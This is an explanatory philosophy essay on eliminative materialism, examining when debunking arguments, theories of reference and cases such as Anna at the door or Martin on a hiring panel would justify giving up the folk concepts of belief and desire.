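# Eliminating belief and desire: when debunking would justify giving up folk mental concepts

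## Belief, desire and what it means to debunk them

Eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, is the view that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily talk about do not exist. Beliefs and desires are the usual targets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, C. D. Broad considered an early form of the view in 1925 and quickly rejected it, and James Cornman coined the name in 1968. The view became a subject of serious debate in the 1980s, mainly through the work of Paul and Patricia Churchland and of Stephen Stich.

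If eliminativists are right, we would have to give up every explanation of what people do that cites their beliefs or desires. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) gives the example of historians asking whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. On the eliminativist view, neither answer is correct, because nobody has ever wanted or thought anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended the existence of beliefs, said this discovery might be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

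Most doubts about what someone believes are far less drastic than the eliminativist's. If a driver who seemed to be ignoring a cyclist turns out not to have seen the cyclist, people correct their explanation and go on talking about what drivers notice and want. How much would have to go wrong with ordinary explanations before people ought to give up the concepts of belief and desire, instead of just using them more carefully?

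### How beliefs and desires explain an action

Anna is looking through the peep-hole in her front door because she thinks someone is knocking. Stich and Ravenscroft offer this as the sort of explanation that almost anyone would accept without a second thought. It doesn't mention that Anna also wants to know who is there, but only because that is so obvious.

Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes, a label that goes back to Bertrand Russell. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. An attitude is a stance someone takes towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Ahmed, who hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life; someone else might fear or doubt the same thing. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the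 attitude people have when they regard something as true. Believing something need not be solemn or even conscious. Most people believe that they have a head but hardly ever think about it.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by appeal to states such as belief and desire. It is very good at some things. For example, anyone can predict that a motorist approaching a red light will stop, and the prediction is nearly always right. Much of the practice is wordless. In Stich and Ravenscroft's baseball example, an umpire who has just thrown out a star player sees the furious manager coming and silently retreats.

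The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that this practice rests on rough laws, and wrote several of them out. One of them, put into plain English, goes like this for any person and any propositions *p* and *q*:

> If a person desires *p*, believes that *q* would lead to *p*, and can make *q* happen, they will make *q* happen unless they have a conflicting desire or a better way to achieve *p*.

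Let *p* be "Anna knows who is at the door" and *q* be "Anna looks through the peep-hole", and the law accounts for her looking. Churchland compared this law to the law of physics that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. The physical law has gaps for numbers, and physicists who use it rely on arithmetical relations between them. In the psychological law the gaps are for propositions, and people rely on logical relations, such as one proposition following from another.

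The law depends on the desire as much as the belief. A person who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think that an umbrella will help. So nobody can infer a single belief from a single action alone, and evidence for one attribution always depends on others. The "unless" clause also allows many exceptions. If Anna stays on the sofa, her friends can say that she wanted to know who it was but was more afraid of being seen. Physicists, too, state laws that hold only when all else is equal, so the clause is not a flaw in itself, but it does mean that one failed prediction is rarely a serious problem for the law.

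According to common sense, beliefs have both causal and semantic properties. A sound caused Anna's belief, and the belief and her curiosity together caused her to go to the door. The belief's semantic properties are that it is about a person at the door and that it is true or false depending on whether anyone is there. (Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", which has nothing special to do with intending.) The everyday explanation needs both kinds of property. Anna goes to the door and not to the window because of what her belief is about. If the state that sent her down the hall had no content, it would be more like a reflex. If it had content but never affected her behaviour, it would explain nothing she did.

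### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what has to be true of Anna for her to have the belief, and therefore about what would be evidence that she has it.

Representationalists think that Anna must have something stored in her head, an inner representation with the content that someone is knocking. In Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in a "language of thought", an inner code common to the whole species. Its role makes it a belief, since Anna can call it up when she draws conclusions or works out what to do. Fodor argued for this view partly from the way people can recombine the elements of their thoughts. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, which is what one would expect if thoughts have parts, as sentences do. For a representationalist, behaviour is evidence of belief roughly as smoke is evidence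 of fire, so psychologists could in principle discover that the belief is missing despite the behaviour, or that it is there when nobody would have guessed. Eric Mandelbaum holds, for example, that someone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd, because the representation has been stored and has begun to influence the person's thinking.

Dispositionalists, who follow Gilbert Ryle's work of the 1940s, see no need for a particular kind of thing behind the pattern. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, gives the example of beer in the fridge. If you go to the fridge when you want a beer, say "yes" when someone asks whether there is any, and are surprised to find none, then you believe that there is beer in the fridge, whatever machinery makes you react that way. Schwitzgebel counts private reactions, such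 as feeling surprise, as well as outward ones. A person can have some of these reactions without the rest. For example, a man may sincerely say that women and men are intellectually equal, yet be surprised when a woman makes an intelligent comment in a meeting. Schwitzgebel says he is somewhere in between believing it and not. On this view, the evidence of belief is how someone acts, reacts and feels across many situations, so a questionnaire, which collects only what people say, can badly mislead.

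Critics call this account superficial because it describes a pattern without giving the mechanism that produces it. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody thinks extraversion requires an inner switch set to "E". Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel's changes to the older dispositionalism do not succeed.

Interpretationists also look to patterns, but in behaviour that an outside observer could make sense of. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a person will do. We can use physics, as when we predict a diver's arc. We can assume that a part will do its job, as when we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Or we can take the "intentional stance", attributing beliefs and desires to the person and expecting them to act rationally in light of them. When Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls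 and stocks up on provisions, her actions seem unrelated until we suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having beliefs just is behaving in patterns that the intentional stance captures, so he accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have some. Donald Davidson instead imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language and has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time. On both versions, successful interpretation is the evidence of belief. Both philosophers also accepted the odd consequence that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

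The encyclopedia's entry on belief describes a case that these accounts treat differently. Rudolfo, an alien whose internal makeup is unknown, steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can say straight away that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist can say that he very likely does. Now suppose that surgeons open Rudolfo's head and find nothing resembling a stored representation. The representationalist has a reason to withdraw the attribution, but the other two do not. An argument can therefore debunk belief on one account without affecting it on another, so anyone who claims that belief is a myth needs to say which account they mean.

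### Why some call folk psychology a theory

Churchland thought it obvious that folk psychology is a theory. Explanations require laws, folk psychology supplies explanations, and words such as "belief" get their meaning from the laws in which they appear, as the technical terms of physics do. Treating folk psychology as a theory also gave Churchland an answer to the old puzzle of how anyone can know that other people have minds. The claim that Anna has beliefs is a hypothesis, credible to the extent that it explains her behaviour better than rival hypotheses do. A Martian with a completely different psychology could reach the same conclusion about her.

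A hypothesis can be false, even when it is about oneself. Wilfrid Sellars laid the groundwork for this idea in 1956 with a story he intended as fiction. In it, a community has no words for thoughts until a man called Jones proposes that a kind of inner speech causes people's outward speech and their intelligent silent behaviour. His neighbours learn to apply the theory to one another and then to themselves, until they can report their own thoughts without checking their own behaviour. They would then talk about their thoughts just as people do now. But Stich and Ravenscroft point out that Jones's theory might be false, in which case all of these confident reports would be wrong.

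Many philosophers deny that we use a theory to understand other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes the main rival view, simulation theory, whose supporters think we use our own minds as models: we feed in pretend beliefs and desires and see what comes out. Other critics say that we mostly respond directly to other people's emotions and projects, and seldom infer hidden causes. Stich and Ravenscroft raise the possibility that we follow only a set of instructions, like those for tying a shoelace. Instructions can work well or badly, but they cannot be a false theory because they make no claims.

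Eliminativists can concede most of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they need only the premise that people have concepts of mental states and that these concepts assign certain properties to the states. The claim "Anna thinks someone is knocking" is true only if Anna is in a state that meets the requirements for being a belief, however her friend arrived at it. Even in Alvin Goldman's version of simulation theory, the simulator uses these concepts at the last step, when deciding which states to ascribe, so the eliminativist still has a target. But this weaker premise leaves open how demanding the requirements are, and if they are modest, it will be hard to show that nothing meets them.

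### Undercutting and rebutting

Debunking an attribution means showing that the grounds for it do not support it. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same two premises in debunking arguments about morality, mathematics, colour and much else. The first is that people's opinions on a subject have no suitable explanatory connection with the facts about it. The second is that anyone who realises this loses their justification for those opinions.

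Korman and Locke (2021) give a clear example in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*. Nysha believes there are monarch butterflies in Namibia because she read it in a book. She then learns that the author made it up, and had never been to Namibia, read anything about it, or spoken to anyone who had been there. Nysha should stop trusting the book, but she has learned nothing about butterflies, and for all she knows the author guessed right.

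Nysha has acquired an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that her evidence does not support her conclusion. A rebutting defeater would be a reason to think that the conclusion is false, such as a thorough survey of Namibian butterflies that found no monarchs. The distinction comes from the epistemologist John Pollock, who stressed in *Defeasible Reasoning* that defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the person who told Nysha about the book's author proves incompetent, the book supports her belief again. She was still right to doubt the book in the meantime. Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, agrees with most epistemologists that even a misleading defeater takes away justification. Korman and Locke add that Nysha may have other grounds for her belief, such as a friend's photographs, which the news about the book does not affect.

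If Anna looks through the peep-hole every time she walks down the hall, whether or not anyone has knocked, her looking is no longer evidence that she thinks someone is there. She may still think so, but the habit undercuts the evidence for that belief. If she was also wearing headphones, and is baffled when a neighbour mentions having knocked, there is some reason to conclude that she had no such belief, and this rebuts the claim that she had it. Cases like Anna's habit may be common. Peter Carruthers argued in 2025 that the belief–desire model deals badly with habits, fast skilled performances and many emotional reactions.

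Korman is explicit that a debunking argument cannot by itself establish that there are no facts of the kind in question. But it can help an eliminativist who has other arguments, by removing people's reasons for resisting those arguments.

### How far a debunking argument reaches

Anna's habit debunks a single attribution of belief to one person. Other debunking arguments cover a whole class of things. As Churchland recalls, people once literally thought that the wind was angry and the river generous. They stopped thinking so, but still called one another angry and generous. The class now in dispute is large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two ways of debunking the claim that these systems have minds: showing that their seemingly intelligent behaviour breaks down on new or slightly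 altered tasks, and giving a different causal account of that behaviour. They treat both as undercutting, and hold that attributions of belief may stand until some defeater turns up. Even a decisive defeater would apply only to language models, and we could still attribute beliefs to people such as Anna.

Eliminativists want a conclusion about every attribution of belief or desire, whether to people, animals or machines. They could try to undercut all these attributions, which would leave nobody with grounds for talking about beliefs but would not show that there are none. Or they could try to rebut them all by showing that nothing has a state that meets the requirements for being a belief or desire. Which of these results, from correcting a single attribution to rebutting them all, would justify dropping the concepts of belief and desire?

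## Elimination, revision and the outcomes between them

When people stopped thinking that the wind could be angry, they kept the concept of anger and applied it to fewer things. People who find that a concept has misled them can respond in at least four ways, and only the last is to say that the concept never applied to anything.

1. Restriction: we keep the concept but stop applying it to some class of things, as with anger and the wind.
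2. Revision: we keep the concept and go on applying it to much the same things, but change what we say about them.
3. Kind dissolution: we accept that the things exist, but replace the category with several narrower ones.
4. Elimination: we conclude that nothing answers to the concept, and stop using it to describe the world.

Correcting a single mistake, such as the one about the driver who hadn't seen the cyclist, changes one attribution but not the concept, so it is none of these outcomes.

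We can distinguish restriction from revision by looking at a case that everyone still accepts. People no longer believe that the wind can be angry, but they mean the same thing as before when they call a neighbour angry, so the change was a restriction. If they had also changed their minds about what a neighbour's anger is, it would have been a revision as well.

The outcome is kind dissolution rather than revision when no single corrected account fits all the members of a category. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths gives the example of jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, although people use it as if it named one. Geologists have to explain the origins of each separately.

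Elimination is justified if the word never described anything, even when people used it as carefully as they could. "Demon" meets this condition, because a priest who said that a demon had possessed someone was not describing anything real, whereas a jeweller who calls a ring jade is talking about a real stone.

### Light, demons and weeds

In 1974 the philosopher Steven Savitt drew a broader distinction between ontologically conservative and ontologically radical theory changes. (A theory's ontology is the list of things that exist if the theory is true.) In a conservative change, the things in the old theory reappear in the new one, often under a very different description. Physicists greatly changed their account of light as they came to identify it with electromagnetic radiation, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no one ever concluded that there is no light.

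In a radical theory change, nothing in the new theory is similar enough to the old theory's entities to be identified with them. Modern theories of schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome, for example, include nothing enough like a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers to count as a demon. Doctors still recognise the strange behaviour that people once blamed on demons, but they explain it without them. An eliminativist about belief can likewise accept that people speak and act as they do, and deny only that beliefs cause them to.

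Restriction, revision and kind dissolution are all conservative in Savitt's sense, however much upheaval they cause. A theory can still be about light even if nearly all its claims about light are false.

A concept can also be useless to science and still refer to real things. The encyclopedia's example is "weed". Whether a plant is a weed depends largely on who is looking at it, and the category cuts across the ones botanists use, so it has no place in botany. But it would be silly to tell a gardener that there are no weeds. The same is true of chairs and clothes. The fact that a word has been dropped is even weaker evidence that it referred to nothing. Doctors no longer speak of consumption, but patients who had it were suffering from a real disease, which we now call tuberculosis.

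The example of weeds is relevant because some well-known arguments against belief are really about what belongs in psychology. Stich argued in 1983 that psychologists should stop classifying mental states by what they are about, because such classification is vague, ignores differences that affect behaviour, and breaks down for very young children and people with mental illnesses. If he was right, belief would be missing from psychologists' list of basic states, but people might still have beliefs, as Stich himself recognised.

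### "No mental states" and "only brain states"

Early eliminativists did not always keep these outcomes apart. Sometimes they said that there are no mental states, just brain states, and at other times that there are mental states, which are just brain states. The two claims sound alike, but if Anna's headache is a state of her brain, she still has a headache, which she couldn't have if there were no mental states.

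W. V. O. Quine made both suggestions within two pages of *Word and Object* (1960). He first asked why anyone should add mental states to bodily states, which "exist anyway". He then asked whether a physicalist, who thinks everything is physical, rejects pain and anger or gives a theory of them, and answered that the difference is "unreal".

Quine's reasoning came from mathematics, according to Tümkaya (2026) in *Method Before Ontology*. Mathematicians sometimes replace a loose notion with an exact one that serves the same purpose. Quine called this explication, and thought it was also a kind of elimination, because the old notion becomes redundant. If physiologists found a bodily condition that did everything we want from the word "angry", we could say that they had told us what anger is or that they had shown how to do without it, and Quine thought it didn't matter which we said.

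Richard Rorty applied similar thinking to sensations in 1965, in what became known as the "disappearance" theory. He compared sensations with demons, which suggests that sensations don't exist, but he also said they might turn out to be brain processes. When James Cornman named eliminative materialism three years later, he took Rorty to mean that talk of sensations refers to brain states, as talk of Zeus's thunderbolts supposedly referred to electrical discharges. But identity is an awkward basis for denying that sensations exist, because if a sensation is identical to a brain process, either both exist or neither does. Cornman also objected that we experience sensations directly and don't merely suppose they exist to explain something.

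In 1972 William Lycan and George Pappas insisted that philosophers must choose between eliminativism, the view that mental words pick out nothing real, and ordinary materialism, the view that they pick out states of the brain. On their account, the second view is still ordinary materialism however much new vocabulary comes with it.

Tümkaya thinks this history is unfair to Quine and Rorty, who knew about the distinction and denied that it was important. Rorty held that we treat the cases differently mainly because of how we react to them. In principle someone could deny that there are tables, but nobody finds it convenient. Readers still disagree about Quine. *Quine's Eliminativism and the Crystal Spheres* attributes to him the unqualified view that there are no mental entities, and calls that view probably close to correct.

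A good reply to Quine's doubt is to ask whether what people said before the theory changed was true. If anger is a bodily condition, many people who said "she is angry" were right, and physiologists can explain what made them right, but nobody who said "a demon has possessed him" was right. A historian reading old letters can translate the first remark into modern terms but has to correct the second.

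Quine's argument also requires a bodily condition that can serve the purpose of the old concept. Where there is one, perhaps it makes little difference whether we call the result explanation or elimination. But Churchland expects neuroscientists to find nothing that matches belief at all well, and Tümkaya notes that Quine himself distinguished his explications from such an ambitious programme of replacement. The hard cases are partial matches, where whether we should speak of explanation or elimination depends on how much a theory can get wrong while its words still refer to something.

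### Emotions and concepts

The best-developed proposals for splitting up a mental category are about emotions and concepts. Both of their authors call themselves eliminativists.

Griffiths starts from how much emotional episodes differ. Someone waiting outside a nightclub feels a sharp poke in the back and spins round, looking threatening and ready to fight. This is an "affect program", a fast, automatic response that humans share in some form with other animals. Someone else reflects on a failing marriage and feels deep guilt. That takes far more thought, can last much longer, and may shape which demands the person concedes during a long negotiation with the spouse and their lawyers. Griffiths also describes people who lose their jobs and go on a killing spree, out of control yet following a script learned from films and the news, but his argument rests mainly on the first two cases.

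Griffiths concludes that emotion is not a natural kind, by which he means a category whose members are alike enough that what scientists learn from a sample will reliably hold for the rest. Neuroscientists can learn about human fear from rats because the two species inherited the same basic mechanism. An octopus also responds to danger, but its response evolved separately, so it may resemble ours only in function, just as the wings of bats and birds both serve for flight but differ greatly in internal structure. Griffiths thinks two states of a single person can also both count as "fear" because they deal with danger, yet work quite differently. If so, a psychologist who studies one and generalises to the other will often draw false conclusions.

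Whether a category is a natural kind depends on what the scientist wants to know. Domestic pets are a useless category for an anatomist, but may be a good one for someone studying domestication.

Griffiths writes that there is no such thing as emotion, but he means it in the sense in which there is no such thing as jade, a name that covers two different minerals. He doesn't deny that people get angry or feel guilty, so his proposal is kind dissolution rather than elimination.

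Griffiths could be wrong about the science. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that complex emotions are elaborations of basic ones. The philosopher Jesse Prinz compares them to cocktails, in which a basic emotion is the liquor that provides the kick. If that is correct, one account might cover all the emotions, and the right outcome would be revision. Griffiths replies that basic emotions can occur without the more complex kind, as in phobias, and can even contradict a person's considered view of a situation. He adds that a category that included everything involving this sort of feeling would take in hunger, thirst and pain, so it would no longer match what people mean by "emotion".

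*Précis of Doing without Concepts* makes a similar case about concepts. Psychologists use the word for the knowledge that comes to mind by default when someone thinks about, say, dogs. Machery argues that there are three kinds of such knowledge: a prototype, which summarises what dogs are typically like; a set of exemplars, which are memories of particular dogs; and a theory, which includes causal knowledge about dogs. People use the three in different mental processes, and Machery thinks they have too little in common for a general science of concepts. He thinks psychologists should write about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

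Machery thinks that if a scientific term doesn't pick out a natural kind, this only creates a presumption against using it. Scientists then have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of dropping it. Losing the word "concept" would make some sentences clumsier, but keeping it encourages researchers to waste time looking for features that all concepts share. Machery doesn't argue that nothing fits the definition of a concept and so there are no concepts. He avoids such arguments because disputes about how words refer keep them from being settled. His own argument is about which words psychologists should use, and it could succeed without showing that concepts don't exist.

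In *Are concepts a natural kind?*, Löhr (2023) reports that the proposal has drawn much opposition. In a commentary published with Machery's article, the psychologist Justin Couchman and three colleagues took the same variety as a reason to keep the word. They said that all animals need to group things that belong together, and that it is no surprise that minds have more than one way of doing something so important. A wider worry is that memory and inference are mixed categories too, and few psychologists want to abandon those. Anyone who wants to split belief into several kinds would therefore need to show more than that beliefs vary.

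### Is kind dissolution eliminativism?

In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, Ramsey (2021) says that Griffiths and Machery's view is not eliminativism. They want scientists to stop using the general word for a category, but they do not deny that its members exist. Ramsey thinks that calling this eliminativism brings back the confusion that Lycan and Pappas cleared up. He also finds it ironic that philosophers who complain about lumping different things together should lump their own view with Churchland's. Their view is nearly the reverse of an instrumentalist's, who might say that there are no beliefs but that talking about them is useful.

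Tümkaya replies that Ramsey has misread the tradition. On Tümkaya's account, eliminative materialism began as a method for dealing with psychological categories that give scientists trouble. Researchers look for a rival theory, test it if it seems promising, and only then decide whether to revise the old category, break it up or retire it. They draw conclusions about what exists only at the end, based on the scientific results. Kind dissolution would then be a normal use of the method.

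Tümkaya notes that the Churchlands, widely seen as the leading eliminativists, were uneasy with the name and preferred "revisionary materialism". Patricia Churchland wrote in 1988 that nobody could know beforehand how far mental categories would be revised, or whether people would end up talking differently. Tümkaya adds that hardly any of the view's founders would count as eliminativists on Ramsey's definition. Even Rorty, who published a paper called "In Defense of Eliminative Materialism", would not.

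Tümkaya may well be right about the founders, but Ramsey's distinction still holds. Someone who follows the method to its end still has to say whether beliefs turned out to exist, and saying that the decision came at the end does not answer that question. Tümkaya agrees with Ramsey that eliminating a term does not by itself eliminate a kind. *Why Should We Eliminate the Concept of Emotion?* (2026) also sides with Ramsey, warning against reading general assumptions about eliminativism into Griffiths's particular argument.

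A philosopher can also reach different outcomes for different concepts. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, observes that Paul Churchland seems to identify the felt qualities of sensations with brain states, a conservative change, while remaining hostile to folk psychology. Calling someone an eliminativist therefore doesn't tell us much unless we also know which concepts they want to eliminate.

### When a divided term should go

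Even if kind dissolution is the right outcome, scientists still have to decide whether to keep the old word as an umbrella term. Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, try to say when they should. They call a concept fragmented when people once assumed that its term had a single meaning but have since found several, none of them privileged, and use different definitions for different theoretical purposes. They give "species", "acid" and "memory" as examples, and mention belief in passing as another candidate.

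They offer two rules of thumb. The more jobs people give a term in their theories, the stronger the case for dropping it, because its meaning is likely to shift from one job to the next. The case is also stronger the more a particular argument depends on the term. For instance, two people who disagree about whether chess is a sport probably disagree about whether a sport has to involve physical skill, and would do better to discuss that.

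Taylor and Vickers argue that defining one's terms isn't always enough to prevent misunderstanding. Their example is a dispute about classical electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and electromagnetic fields. Mathias Frisch argued that the theory is inconsistent, and Gordon Belot and others disagreed. Although Frisch had said what he meant by "theory", the two sides had slightly different versions of the theory in mind, and the difference was enough to make one version inconsistent and the other consistent.

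Taylor and Vickers recommend dropping a term only where it causes trouble. For example, "hard" is too vague when an engineer comparing materials needs to say whether they resist scratching, denting or breaking, but the engineer can still use the word to describe a chair.

Taylor and Vickers think that dropping a word unnecessarily does little harm, since people can always say what they mean in other terms. That is plausible for "hard", because engineers already have the other terms, but less plausible for "belief", because psychologists would first have to find the narrower states and show that these explain more than belief does. Dropping "belief" could do far more harm outside the laboratory. Whether people could give up talking about beliefs, or might keep doing so as a useful fiction, is a separate question. Taylor and Vickers also explicitly leave aside Churchland's kind of eliminativism,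 so a psychologist can use their rules to decide when to avoid the word "belief", but not whether anyone has beliefs.

### A man who says one thing and does another

Suppose Martin sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent. But on a hiring panel, he keeps ranking women below men with equally strong applications. Does he believe what he says?

A restricted concept of belief would exclude opinions that people sincerely state but do not act on. Martin then doesn't believe that women and men are equally intelligent, even though he thinks he does. He still believes, in the old sense of the word, that the panel meets on Tuesday, because he turns up. But giving conduct priority over speech needs defending. Martin could believe that women and men are equally intelligent but may be acting on a stronger desire to please a sexist chairman.

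A revision would still count Martin's opinion as a belief but change our account of what believing involves. Perhaps a real belief can influence what someone says and how they argue without affecting everything they do. Or perhaps believing is a matter of degree, and Martin is somewhere between believing and not believing, as Schwitzgebel says of a similar man. The new account would also have to cover Martin's belief about Tuesday, though the change would be harder to notice there because everything he says and does about Tuesday is consistent.

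Kind dissolution would require psychologists to discover that one sort of state lies behind Martin's statements and another behind his snap judgements of applications. He would then have a belief about equality in one sense and lack it in the other. Asking which was his real belief would be like asking whether jadeite or nephrite is the real jade. Griffiths expects to learn a lot from people who have an emotion in one sense but not in another, and Martin might be just as useful to someone studying belief. His inconsistency alone wouldn't show that there are two sorts of state, since one sort can have different effects in different circumstances. Psychologists would need to show that what they learn about the first sort regularly fails to hold for the second.

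If elimination is correct, Martin does not believe that women and men are equally intelligent. He doesn't believe that they are unequal either, or that the panel meets on Tuesday. Something in his brain causes his words and something causes his rankings, but nothing in him has the properties a belief must have.

An eliminativist has to say the same about Martin's colleague Ruth, who says that women and men are equally intelligent and ranks them accordingly. Her words and actions match, so Martin's inconsistency gives us no reason to think that she lacks beliefs. To justify elimination, someone would have to show that belief doesn't correctly explain Ruth's behaviour either, and that it still wouldn't under any corrected account of belief.

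## How wrong a theory can be before its terms refer to nothing

Suppose psychologists discover that much of what people ordinarily assume about Ruth's beliefs is false. She often doesn't know what she believes, many of her beliefs contradict one another, and good evidence rarely changes them. She may have no beliefs, or she may have them and people were wrong about what beliefs are like.

Eliminativists usually infer from the failings of folk psychology that there are no beliefs. Stich pointed out in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that this doesn't follow. People were badly wrong about the sun for thousands of years, but the sun still existed. Stich had argued for eliminativism himself, and had assumed the missing step would be easy to supply. That step would have to be a claim about reference, the relation between a word and whatever it picks out. We might learn from a theory of reference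 how badly people can misdescribe something and still be talking about it.

### Fitting the description

According to description theories of reference, a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions that competent speakers associate with it. In the strictest version, a thing has to fit all or nearly all of them. An eliminativist who accepts this version needs to find only a few mistakes in the descriptions speakers associate with "belief" to show that there are no beliefs.

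Stich thought that if a few false claims were enough to show that a theory's terms refer to nothing, eliminativism would be true but trivial, since nobody ever supposed that common sense was right about everything. The same reasoning would also eliminate almost everything else, because every theory that scientists now accept probably contains a few false claims.

The philosopher David Lewis had a more forgiving version. He treated mental words as theoretical terms, defined together by the causal roles the theory gives them. Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, reports that Stich had this version in mind as the missing step.

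To apply the method, we collect the platitudes about belief and desire and join them into one long sentence, which we can write as *T*(belief, desire). We then take out the two mental words and put variables in their places:

> There are states *x* and *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*).

The new sentence contains no mental words. It describes two unnamed states by what causes them, what they cause, and how they interact. Belief is whatever state occupies the place of *x*, and desire whatever state occupies the place of *y*. We have to define them together because neither has much of a role alone. A sound causes *x* in Anna, but *x* makes her go to the door only if *y* is present too. The state that plays a role is called its realiser, and Anna's realisers are presumably states of her brain.

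If the platitudes contain any mistake, nothing plays the role exactly. Lewis therefore allowed the terms of a slightly mistaken theory to refer to whatever comes close enough to playing the role. If nothing comes close, the terms refer to nothing. Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, notes that Churchland's argument still works under this looser standard, because Churchland thinks folk psychology is radically false, not just wrong in places.

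### Ten platitudes and a pass mark

Suppose folk psychology consists of ten platitudes about belief, four of which count double because they seem central. Neuroscientists then find a type of brain state that fits five of the ten. Is that close enough for "belief" to refer to that type of state?

| Platitude | Points | True of the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are about things, and can be true or false | 2 | Yes |
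| Perception gives people beliefs | 2 | Yes |
| Beliefs and desires together cause actions | 2 | Yes |
| Sincere statements express beliefs | 2 | No |
| Beliefs last while nobody is thinking about them | 1 | Yes |
| People can lose one belief and keep the rest | 1 | Yes |
| People usually know what they believe | 1 | No |
| People believe what obviously follows from their beliefs | 1 | No |
| People drop beliefs when they meet strong contrary evidence | 1 | No |
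| People rarely hold contradictory beliefs | 1 | No |

The state scores 8 points out of 14, or 57%. If the pass mark is 55%, the state is close enough to count as belief, and people have beliefs. But if every platitude counts equally, the state fits 5 out of 10, or 50%, and there are no beliefs, even though we have learned nothing new about the brain.

The way we count platitudes matters too. If we split the one about perception into separate platitudes about sight, hearing and touch, the state would fit 7 out of 12, or 58%, and would pass without any weighting.

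A follower of Lewis can reply that "near enough" is vague in the way that "tall" is, and that vague words still have clear cases. That seems right, since a state that fitted nine of the ten platitudes would count as near enough on any sensible scoring, and a state that fitted only one would not. Churchland expects folk psychology to turn out so wrong that where we set the threshold won't matter, but it will matter if he is only half right.

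### Tigers and phlogiston

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that description theories were wrong about words like "tiger" and "water". Devitt and Porter (2021) recount one of Kripke's cases in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*. Suppose we discover that the animals we call tigers have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion has fooled everyone who ever saw one. Nothing would fit the usual description of a tiger, but Kripke thought the word would still refer to those animals.

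On the causal-historical theory, which replaced the description theory, somebody first applies a word to samples of a kind. Others learn the word from that person and pass it on, and this chain makes each speaker's use refer to the same kind. The speakers may know very little about the kind, and much of what they believe about it may be false.

William Lycan applied this theory to belief in 1988. Lycan was "entirely willing to give up fairly large chunks" of the common-sense view of belief. On this view, the word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind" that psychologists have yet to understand. Lycan expected that kind to be some sort of inner state that carries information, perhaps with only a few of the properties people now attribute to beliefs. The state in the table would easily count as a belief. A state that fitted two or three of the platitudes would apparently count too, provided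 the right causal chain linked it to the word.

Stich, with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, objected that this makes it hard to see how anything could fail to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from things as they burned. Chemists now think that burning things combine with oxygen, and that there is no phlogiston. But Lycan's view seems to allow us to say that phlogiston exists and is what we call oxygen. The earlier chemists were in causal contact with oxygen, and were just wrong about many things, including whether burning things release it or take it in.

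A causal theorist can resist this by setting stricter conditions for attaching a word to a kind. Someone who points at a tiger and names it is also pointing at a cat, a mammal and an animal, so pointing alone doesn't seem to settle which kind the word names. Many philosophers conclude that the speaker must also have some true description in mind. Chemists introduced "phlogiston" for something that leaves a burning object, and if that description has to be true, the word refers to nothing.

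This keeps the obvious verdict that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, but it again raises the question of how much of a description has to be true. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, argues that causes can fix the reference of some terms even when the speaker has no true description in mind. "Belief" looks like a hard case for that approach, because nobody can point at a sample of belief. In Sellars's story, Jones introduces thoughts by describing what they do.

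### Stich's change of mind

Stich, Ramsey and Garon concluded that the right theory of reference must be stricter than Lycan's and looser than the naive description theory. By 1991 Stich thought this was a mistake, because there was no right theory for such cases.

He began by noting that philosophers choose between theories of reference mostly by consulting intuitions. Suppose a man did survive three days inside a great fish, but the biblical story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about someone else. On the description theory, "Jonah" refers to the man in the fish. The usual intuition is that it refers to the man the tales were about, and philosophers count this in favour of the causal-historical theory.

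Stich took these intuitions to come from a folk theory of reference that people use without being able to state. He thought folk theories work well enough in everyday situations but needn't have an answer for every strange case.

Stich suggested a test. People start with a theory they think is largely correct and imagine having to replace its claims one by one with very different ones. At each step, they ask whether the old theory's main term still referred to anything. He said that when the imagined errors became serious, most people he tried this on no longer had clear intuitions. If that is typical, and eliminativists are right about how bad folk psychology is, then their claim that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false.

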